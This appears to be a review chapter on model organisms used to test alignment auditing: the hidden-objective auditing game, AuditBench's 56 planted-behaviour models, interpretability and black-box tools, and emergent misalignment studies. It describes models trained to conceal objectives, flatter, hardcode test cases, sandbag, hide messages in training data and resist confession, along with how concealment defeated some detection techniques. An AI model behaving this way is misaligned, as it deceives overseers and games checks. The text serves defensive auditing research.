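margin = [log p(better) − log p₀(better)] − [log p(worse) − log p₀(worse)]

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability the model gave it before this stage. The loss is −log σ(β × margin), where β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

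In an invented example, the better answer defends the toaster. Training raises its log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the worse answer's from −35 to −36, so the margin is 2 − (−1) = 3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55. The worse answer is still more likely, so training would continue.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) is similar but doesn't need pairs. It works from separate lists of good and bad answers.

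Researchers give many model organisms a further round of training because the models readily describe their trait when asked. Such a model is a poor test of an interpretability tool, since a direct question works just as well. Researchers generally collect conversations in which the model reveals its trait, rewrite the answers to remove the admission, and fine-tune the model on the rewritten versions. With preference training, they can also use the original admissions as examples of bad answers.

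### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One team trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to find it.

The organism's objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, then use its scores in place of human ratings. The chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

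To create this objective, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about roughly 50 such mistakes. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that end by recommending a film. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of these mistakes. If the model also exploited those five, it had probably learned the general objective rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained the model to conceal the objective.

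Three of the four teams found it, using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The game therefore can't show that SAEs would have been enough without the data. The SAE in the study's interpretability audit was also trained on text that included the invented documents, an advantage that an auditor of a real model might not have.

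Human players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent had chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, and it too uncovered the hidden goal. In another example, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour.

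### The open replication

Outside researchers needed a model organism they could download. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instilled the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its training data.

The replication kept the invented documents but simplified the next stage by using DPO. The original had used fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, which is hard to run with open software. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several answers, scored them by how many relevant mistakes each exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. The model came to exploit the five held-out mistakes more often as well. Fine-tuning only on high-scoring answers generalised less well.

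The Llama model learned the same objective as the original model, but two techniques that had exposed the objective in the original almost never worked on the Llama model after it was trained to conceal it. The first technique has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which revealed something about reward-model mistakes in 1.2% of the original model's samples. The second has the model continue a third-person description of the assistant, which did so in 11.4%. Both techniques worked on the Llama model before the concealment training. Because the base model, the preference training and the concealment training had all changed, it is unclear which change mattered.

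Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then tried Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE's training text was unrelated to the hidden objective. They added up each latent's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the DPO prompts, and read through the 20 latents with the highest totals. Latent 30277 stood out. It was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote, and it was also active on the invented documents.

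This is encouraging because one latent from an off-the-shelf SAE connected several otherwise unrelated habits. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the same latent responds to machine learning, chemistry terms and other technical text, so an auditor who read its usual examples might well not have investigated it further. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

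*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, an outside follow-up, used the released models and data to look for latents that distinguish answers that hide the objective from answers that admit it. The difference replicated across separate releases of the data, but only when the analysis covered the assistant's answers alone, because averaging over whole conversations hid it. Some of the latents seemed to distinguish the answers because of training, while others reflected language patterns the base model already had.

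### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single organism can't show whether a tool works in general. AuditBench, the suite that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, has 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours:

| Behaviour | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Flattery | Always flatters the user |
| Emotional bond | Steers conversations so that the user becomes attached to it |
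| Self-promotion | Slants summaries in its own favour |
| Defer to users | Agrees with users who are wrong |
| Increasing pep | Becomes far more upbeat as a conversation goes on |
| Defend objects | Defends the dignity of inanimate objects |
| Animal welfare | Withholds information from users who might harm animals |
| Contextual optimism | Gives Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback |
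| Anti AI regulation | Is sceptical when discussing specific AI laws |
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions |
| Hallucinates citations | Invents sources on AI safety |
| Hardcode test cases | Presents code that only passes the tests as a full solution |
| Reward wireheading | Writes reward functions that a model could exploit |
| Data poisoning | Hides messages about AI welfare in text it believes is training data |

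The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it (transcript distillation or synthetic documents) with two ways of training the model not to confess it (ordinary fine-tuning or KTO). They did all the training with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than unmodified Llama did.

The models needed the training against confession. Before it, models made by transcript distillation confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those made from documents on about 51%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 announcement of the suite. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%. The researchers later fixed a fault in the KTO data, retrained the KTO models and repeated the experiments. The success rates below come from the retrained models.

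The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can set instructions for the target model and converse with it in every setting, and it gets one extra tool in most of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent investigates each target 16 times in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

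Ten guesses is a lot, and some broad guesses will be right by luck. The agent gets ten in every setting, however, so the comparison between tools is still fair. A more awkward problem is that Llama has flaws nobody planted, and an agent that correctly reports one gets no credit.

### The white-box tools

White-box tools read or change a model's internals. AuditBench uses four kinds, with steering in two versions, which makes five tools in all.

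The tool again uses Goodfire's SAE, at layer 50 of Llama's 80. It runs the target on 50 fixed prompts and takes the 50 most active latents at each token. It then discards latents about spelling or grammar, along with any token whose latents don't have a common theme. The agent sees the labels of the remaining latents.

The logit lens is a simpler tool. It converts a token's vector into scores for the next token partway through the model instead of after the last layer:

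scores at layer l = U × h(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, and U is the table of weights that the model uses to produce its final output. Suppose a prompt asks about a new law, and "burden" scores highly at layer 50 but not in the final output. An investigator might guess that the model has a hostile view of regulation that it doesn't express. AuditBench's version shows only tokens where the layer-50 prediction differs greatly from the final one.

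The researchers calculated two steering directions, both of which apply at layer 40 and at every token. They calculated the first from the difference between an honest and a deceptive answer. The second is based on prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. To calculate it, they subtracted the activations for a bland opening from those for an opening that invites a confession. The agent can compare the steered answer with the normal one.

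An activation oracle lets an investigator ask about an activation and get an answer in ordinary language. It is a copy of the base model with LoRA weights trained for this purpose. The investigator takes an activation from the target model, inserts it at the oracle's first layer, and asks a question such as "What is the model thinking about?" AuditBench asks the same question five times at each token because the answers vary.

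The choice of layer also affects how well oracles work. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained the oracles in *Activation Oracles* on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. Activations from the first tenth of the layers gave much worse results. On tests where a model keeps a secret, activations from the halfway point gave better results than those from the three-quarter point. In Llama, the halfway point is layer 40.

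An oracle is itself a language model, so the wording of a question can sway its answer, as can the order of the options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) accounts for option order when measuring whether a model treats a conversation as a test. It asks the oracle to choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the scores. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training recipe strongly affects what tools reveal. It gives the oracle the difference between the organism's activation and the reference model's, so the oracle's description should focus on what fine-tuning changed.

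### Which tools helped

The black-box tools in AuditBench use only the target's inputs and outputs. They include prefilling, sampling the user's next message, and having the target continue plain text without a chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results at once. Petri is a separate auditing program that holds its own conversations with the target and gives the agent summaries of them.

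| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user messages or plain text, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best result, scaffolded plain text's 58.0% average success rate, depends heavily on how the researchers made the organisms. The tool succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained models that had the milder training against confession, and on 82.6% with those that had KTO. The overall average therefore implies a rate of only about 31% on the transcript-distilled models. This gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when given plain text to continue. The 58.0% average is a poor guide to how the tool would perform on a model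 that acquired its behaviour in some other way.

White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups. The table compares their average with chat alone.

| How the organisms were made | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Transcripts, then ordinary fine-tuning | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points lower |
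| Transcripts, then KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The average also combines tools with different results. Honesty steering scored about 11 points below chat alone on the first group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51% there. Most of that improvement probably came from activation oracles and the confession-based steering, because Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

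SAEs did help with individual behaviours. One model was trained on documents to oppose AI regulation and given the milder training against confession. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on this model with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. AI governance and criticism of government appeared in the SAE's labels, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. The researchers had tuned their tools' settings on 12 models including this one, so it is a favourable case.

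No white-box tool helped expose contextual optimism, but scaffolded user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In this method, the target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated such users.

Black-box tools may not be better in every setting. In an earlier auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The main AuditBench results also come from one base model. The researchers have released versions based on Qwen3 14B, so someone could check whether the ranking of tools holds there.

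### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Agents are expensive to run, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without one. In the first test, they gave a tool's entire output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. In the second, they told a judge the right answer and asked whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

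Agents given a tool for having the target model continue plain text never used it in two thirds of runs. With the basic version of the tool, agents succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. Both versions used the same underlying technique, so the problem was that agents used it too little and with too little imagination.

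A tool can also distract an agent from a method that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. This helped with some behaviours, such as deferring to users, which agents identified in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But success on the animal-welfare models fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Honesty steering had a worse effect, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

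The last reason is that a clue is easier to recognise when you know the answer. On the model that hardcodes test cases, the SAE found a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". This is an excellent clue to anyone who knows the behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. Similarly, Petri's summaries of the increasingly upbeat model described its rising enthusiasm quite directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

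When researchers already know which trait they planted, finding a relevant SAE latent, such as latent 30277 in the open replication, shows that the information is available, but not that an auditor would notice it among hundreds of others. As Sheshadri and colleagues say, a more capable agent might narrow this gap. However, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports later work in which activation oracles still gave interpretability agents no clear gains.

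### One trait in several organisms

Other researchers use organisms to study the trait itself. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models on insecure code. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made cleaner organisms by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or reckless advice about extreme sports.

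In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones to get a direction for the misbehaviour. All the organisms they compared came from the same base model, so cosine similarity between their directions is meaningful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the directions from different training sets mostly had similarities above 0.8. Removing a direction taken from one organism also reduced misbehaviour in others.

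Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found something similar in the three published organisms based on Qwen2.5-14B, which shared a direction at 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance. Nadaf argues that much of the structure is already in the base model. He extracted a small set of directions from the original chat model by having it read the same answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked more than the general misbehaviour.

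If the organisms all rely on something in their common base model, their agreement is less surprising. It shows that three training sets affected one model similarly, which is weaker evidence about other models.

A shared direction doesn't establish that the same components are involved. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three organisms from the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, using the same three kinds of advice. They copied attention head outputs from each organism into the base model, one head at a time, and measured how far this moved the activations along that organism's misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked among the top five of 368 in every organism. Three randomly chosen sets of five heads would almost never share even one.

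They then ran the reverse test, replacing the outputs of each organism's top five heads with the base model's and counting the misaligned answers.

| Organism | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing those layers. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between organisms. Using their outputs from a different organism restored 59% to 119% of their original effect on which answer the model preferred.

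These tests used only nine prompts, and the answers for measuring preference all came from the medical organism. The three heads might also matter after almost any fine-tuning, since Li and Subramani found that circuits for unrelated tasks can share most of their components. As a control, Haseeb and Tahir applied the replacement to a model trained on harmless medical advice, where it changed little, but they didn't check whether the same three heads ranked highest in that model.

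The shared direction depends on the choice of training sets. In all three standard sets, a user asks for advice and gets a reply. Li and colleagues added insecure code and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and rewrote some of the advice as code with the same content. They used Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and averaged the similarities over layers.

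| Base model | Training sets compared | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, as conversation and as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The format of the training data made a large difference even when the content stayed the same. Changing the format also cut misalignment by about half on average, so the directions from the rewritten sets may be noisier, which could explain some of the difference. Noise can't explain all of it, because when the researchers removed the insecure-code organism's direction from the medical organism, misaligned answers became more common. The original finding seems to hold for organisms trained on conversational advice, but not for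 emergent misalignment in general.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is even more sceptical. It found that the misbehaviour was easy to induce but brittle, and that activation changes swung back and forth during training regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

The hardest test is whether a direction carries over to another model family. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four families. Because their coordinates differ, the study fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to translate the directions. The translated directions reduced unwanted code in the answers by 13 to 46 percentage points, but random directions of the same size did about as well, so the reduction doesn't show that the directions carry over between families.

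## How an organism's training recipe changes what the tools find

In AuditBench, a tool's score also depended on how researchers had trained the organism. Other groups have studied this effect directly, mostly with model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model's internals with those of its base model.

Diffing an organism against its base model is easier than comparing two unrelated models. The organism starts from the base model's weights, so their activations usually keep much the same coordinates, and a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's to see what fine-tuning changed.

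### Reading a trait from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that this remainder can reveal an organism's trait even while both models read text that has nothing to do with it. They studied narrow fine-tuning, in which the training examples all concern one subject, as they do for most organisms. The method has four steps:

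1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of random web text and save the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. At each of the five positions, average the difference between the two models over all the passages.
3. Convert the average difference into words.
4. Add a multiple of it to the organism's activations while the organism answers ordinary requests.

Step 2 calculates, for each position j:

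δ(j) = average of [h_organism(j) − h_base(j)]

In an invented example with three passages, the differences at one position are (3, 1), (2, −2) and (4, 1). The second numbers cancel out, so the average is (3, 0). Averaging removes changes that depend on the passage and keeps those that occur whatever the model reads.

For step 3, the researchers used the logit lens and a related method, Patchscope, which gave clearer results. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt that repeats a few unrelated words, such as "cat → cat, seven → seven, ?". The model tends to continue the pattern, so its next-token probabilities show which words it associates with the vector. In step 4, they used the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent.

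One organism had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as an oven temperature of 450°F. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model produced something like a baking manual. An organism trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with stock tips.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers written by another model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each organism had learned, and a second model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, while a 4 or 5 required specific details.

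| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

Minder and colleagues treat these results, impressive for such a simple tool, mainly as a warning about the organisms. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace, and training on a single professional domain left a weaker trace than the organisms' training did.

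They also compared some of the organisms with the model from before chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned in chat training, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A developer's ordinary training probably wouldn't make one subject stand out so clearly.

Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by representing "cakes" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along the average difference with the base model's value:

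h′ = h_organism + [(h_base − h_organism) · d] d

Here d is the average difference scaled to length 1. The change made the organisms worse at predicting their training documents. It made the Qwen and Llama organisms better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the direction were a product of overfitting. The Gemma organisms got slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but this also happened when the researchers replaced unrelated directions, so that result is hard to interpret.

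The proposed remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data. With 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding just 4,000 unrelated web passages greatly reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged more than 2 out of 5. The drawback was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, where 4,000 passages almost completely removed the trace but also weakened the model's knowledge of the false facts. If both the trace and the trait weaken, it is unclear whether the organism has become more realistic or has just learned less.

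### The same trait from seven recipes

*The Model Organism Lottery* deals with this problem by matching organisms on how often they show their trait. It covers 61 organisms built from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks. The quirks are a set of eight false facts about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations.

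The researchers measured each organism's quirk expression rate, the share of its answers to 435 relevant prompts that showed the quirk. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until organisms with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. This matters because an organism that shows its quirk more often could be easier for the tools to read, regardless of its training recipe. In OLMo, the expression rates were 23–31% for cakes, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. They also checked that the quirks almost never appeared in answers to unrelated prompts.

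Six of the seven recipes add a separate round of training to a finished model: transcript distillation, synthetic documents or DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, changes the model's original preference training instead. OLMo's developers published their training data, so the researchers could edit or add examples in the original set of about 378,000 preference pairs and rerun that stage. Less than 2.5% of the pairs carried the quirk. Integrated DPO is closer than the other recipes to how a real model might pick up an unwanted habit.

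They then applied four tools to the difference between each organism and its ancestor: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens adjusts an activation for the average effect of the later layers before converting it into token scores, which makes it more useful in early layers. They also tried SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 on 12 of the Gemma organisms. Only one scored above the level expected from noise, and only slightly, so the SAE results are in an appendix.

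The next table shows how much probability the logit lens gave to quirk-related words at OLMo's last layer, on text not chosen for its connection to the quirks.

| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Transcripts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.7% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
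| Documents | 2.4% | 0.0% | Excluded |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.0% | Excluded |

A different recipe gives the highest scores for each quirk. The logit lens would seem excellent if tested only on submarine organisms trained on transcripts, but useless if tested only on cake organisms trained the same way. The document-trained cake organisms had the highest scores in their column despite showing the quirk slightly less often than the others, so a stronger quirk can't be the reason. Many of the scores near zero are within the noise, so the order of recipes lower down each column is unreliable. The researchers left out the document-trained submarine organisms because an investigator could often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers.

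Organisms trained with integrated DPO came closest to showing a consistent pattern. They were the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, for almost every quirk and on both base models. The pattern was less consistent with the logit lens, where the Italian food quirk was an exception when the researchers took the best result from three layers.

### When mixing in ordinary data fails

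Mixing unrelated data into the quirk training data had no reliable effect on how easily the quirk could be found when models were matched on how often they expressed it. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. These mixes contained equal amounts of quirk and unrelated data. In the earlier study, a far smaller share of unrelated data had greatly reduced the trace.

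One possible reason for the disagreement is that Minder and colleagues didn't hold the strength of the trait constant, so some of the reduction they saw may have come from organisms that had learned less. The two studies also used different tools, quirks and recipes, since Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment used only synthetic documents about false facts. The later study also has a flaw that the researchers discovered only after the experiments. About 36% of the dataset that supplied the unrelated conversations was duplicates, so many mixed organisms probably saw the same conversations repeatedly.

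The source of the quirk examples also mattered. The researchers retrained several submarine organisms on examples written entirely by a language model rather than adapted from existing datasets. At similar expression rates, the new organisms were generally harder to read, and the ranking of the recipes changed again.

### Data order, base model and reference model

Chance differences between training runs could have produced these results, so the researchers trained each OLMo cake organism three times with the data in different orders. The tools' scores varied little between the repeats and much more between recipes. This is evidence against chance, but the tools generally did poorly on the cake quirk, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. Repeating the training runs with the submarine quirk would be a better test.

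Changing the base model had a larger effect. For the Italian food quirk, the recipes ranked similarly in OLMo and Gemma with activation oracles and steering. For cakes the rankings differed substantially, and for submarines the results were mixed. A tool that works on an organism made from one model may fail on an organism made from another, even with the same recipe and quirk.

The results also depend on whether a reference model is subtracted. Activation oracles gave the Italian-food organisms roughly equal scores without a reference and very different scores with one. The choice of reference can matter too. The main comparison used the shared ancestor from before preference training, and another used a "sibling" given the same preference training without the quirk. Activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference, but the logit lens often didn't.

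An auditor of a real model may have no suitable reference model to compare it with. The developer will have earlier checkpoints, but these could already have the unwanted behavior, in which case the comparison would mostly miss it.

### Organisms trained on another organism's answers

Integrated DPO requires a developer's full preference data and a long training run. *The Model Organism Lottery* found a less resource-intensive way to make organisms that are hard to interpret. An existing organism, the teacher, answers a set of relevant prompts, and the researchers train a clean model, the student, on the answers. They used OLMo teachers for Gemma students and Gemma teachers for OLMo students, because a model can pick up traits from a teacher with the same base model even when the answers don't show them.

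They trained 96 students and matched most of them to their teachers' expression rates. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% on organisms trained directly. The teacher's own recipe still mattered:

| Teacher's recipe | Oracle accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| DPO, including integrated | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

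Students of ordinary DPO teachers were even harder for the tools to interpret than integrated DPO organisms, at 6.0% compared with 10.8%. The researchers suggest that direct training teaches an organism the odd style of its training data along with the quirk, and that the tools partly detect this style. A student learns the quirk only from text in its teacher's normal style.

Training a student on another model's answers isn't enough by itself to make its quirk hard for oracles to detect. Oracles did relatively well on students whose teachers showed the quirk only because of their prompt. Some of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated answers, which makes the comparison less reliable.

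### Damaged organisms and leaked training data

An organism can also be a poor test because its training has damaged it. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Arcadia Alignment compared three groups of published organisms with their base models: AuditBench, the emergent misalignment models, and a set trained to play characters such as a poetic or a loving assistant.

Most of the organisms did well on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But they became worse at following precise instructions and predicting web text, and nearly all expressed less consistent preferences when asked to choose between outcomes. One AuditBench model based on Qwen3 14B, trained to defer to users, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Otherwise, it filled the section with stray tokens or left it out.

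Several organisms also repeated their training material when the prompt didn't call for it. The AuditBench organism trained to write exploitable reward functions was given only the words "Imagine a world" and produced text about the lack of transparency of PRISM-4, the fictional model in its training documents. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the document-trained Qwen3 14B organisms, with no instruction that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its developer.

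In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the organism's hidden quirk as though it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all completions revealed the quirk in response to an unrelated prompt. An auditor who read just a few dozen random completions would have a good chance of seeing one, without using any interpretability tool.

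Commenters on the post disputed how much of this was damage. One of AuditBench's makers said they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, using a new chat format for Qwen with no reasoning section, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning. The maker added that the Qwen models were secondary and that all of AuditBench's core results came from Llama. Another commenter had seen similar training seriously harm reasoning in other Qwen models.

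This addresses the complaint about reasoning better than the one about leaks. The 15.2% figure comes only from Qwen, so it can't be applied to the Llama organisms. But AuditBench's plain-text tool succeeded on document-trained Llama models, which suggests that they too readily reproduced their documents.

Another reply criticised the measurements. The commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that a model trained to flatter or write poetically should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The falls in MMLU scores were small and mostly affected organisms of this kind. On this view, the organisms' quirks are too conspicuous for a hard auditing test, but the organisms aren't broken. The objection is fair for models with a deliberately extreme personality, but weaker for an organism meant to pass as a normal assistant while hiding something,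 because any unrelated oddity gives an auditor a reason to look more closely.

### Finding leaks by comparing perplexity

A small team of independent researchers replied to Arcadia Alignment's post that they had found similar leaks in many public organisms outside AuditBench, including models with backdoors. In a paper from 2026, they propose a way to search for leaks using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

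perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method has three steps:

1. Give the organism the openings of many texts and have it complete them.
2. Measure each completion's perplexity under the organism and under a trusted reference model.
3. Rank the completions by the gap between the two, and read the ones at the top.

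Suppose a completion about PRISM-4 has a perplexity of 5 under the organism and 40 under the reference, while a soup recipe has perplexities of 5 and 6. The gaps are 35 and 1, so the PRISM-4 completion ranks first. This method compares a model with its reference using outputs and token probabilities instead of activations.

The team says that for many public organisms, completions that reveal the trait often appear among the top 10 or 100, and some are copies of training examples. They also report that an AuditBench auditor with this tool succeeded 73% of the time on average, better than with any other tool tested so far, and nearly always on the document-trained models. This auditing result was due to appear in an updated version of their paper, and nobody else seems to have checked it.

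The team doesn't claim that the tool would do as well on a real deceptive model. Such a model wouldn't have learned its deception from thousands of documents describing it, so it would have none to leak. They suggest that anyone building an organism to test auditing should make sure it resists the team's method.

### Three criteria for a sound organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, turn concerns like these into measurements of whether an organism reliably shows its trait, keeps its general abilities, and produces text and activations that look natural next to its base model's. By their count, all 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the trait, but none had fully tested general chat ability.

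| Criterion | Measurement | Why a failure matters |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | How often it appears with its trigger, and how often without | A weak trait can make a good tool look bad, and a trait that appears everywhere needs no tool |
| General ability | MMLU, and MT-Bench, on which a language model grades chat answers | A damaged model may represent its trait differently from a working one |
| Natural text | Whether a language model can tell the organism's written reasoning from its base model's | Odd writing draws an auditor's attention |
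| Natural activations | How many trait-related words Patchscope finds in the average activation difference | Diffing tools succeed too easily |

They express the last three criteria on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the base model. For ability, the score is the organism's result divided by the base model's, up to a maximum of 1. For written reasoning, it is:

naturalness = 2 × (1 − classifier accuracy)

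This score also has a maximum of 1, which a classifier gets when it is right half the time, no better than guessing. A classifier that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5. For activations, the score is 1 minus the share of the words Patchscope produces that relate to the trait.

Wang and colleagues first applied the criteria to Pando, a suite that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each Pando organism is a copy of Gemma 2 2B with a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car with certain attributes. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train new versions of 80 organisms that Zhong and colleagues had fine-tuned on the right answers. Each new version was trained to follow the same rule as the original.

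The original organisms kept 85.7% of their base model's MT-Bench score and scored only 0.47 for the naturalness of their reasoning. The DPO versions did significantly better on both. One original organism had learned to answer with a single word and gave no reasons even when asked to explain its decision. An auditor would learn less from questioning it than from questioning a normal model with the same rule, so interpretability tools would look more valuable by comparison.

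### When damage hides a trait

Wang and colleagues ran nine tools on the original and retrained Pando organisms, and the results differed. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the criteria explained about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens's results changed.

A similar pattern appeared across 19 of the OLMo organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens's success correlated with MMLU scores (0.76), MT-Bench scores (0.61) and the naturalness of written reasoning (0.58). In one pair of cake organisms, both showed the quirk equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation and the other answered normally. The logit lens found more words related to the quirk in the one that answered normally.

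Poor training can bias a test in either direction. Narrow training can make a trait too easy to find by leaving traces of its subject in every activation, while damage to the model can hide the trait from a tool that would have found it in an undamaged model. Both can happen in the same model, so a middling score may reflect both biases.

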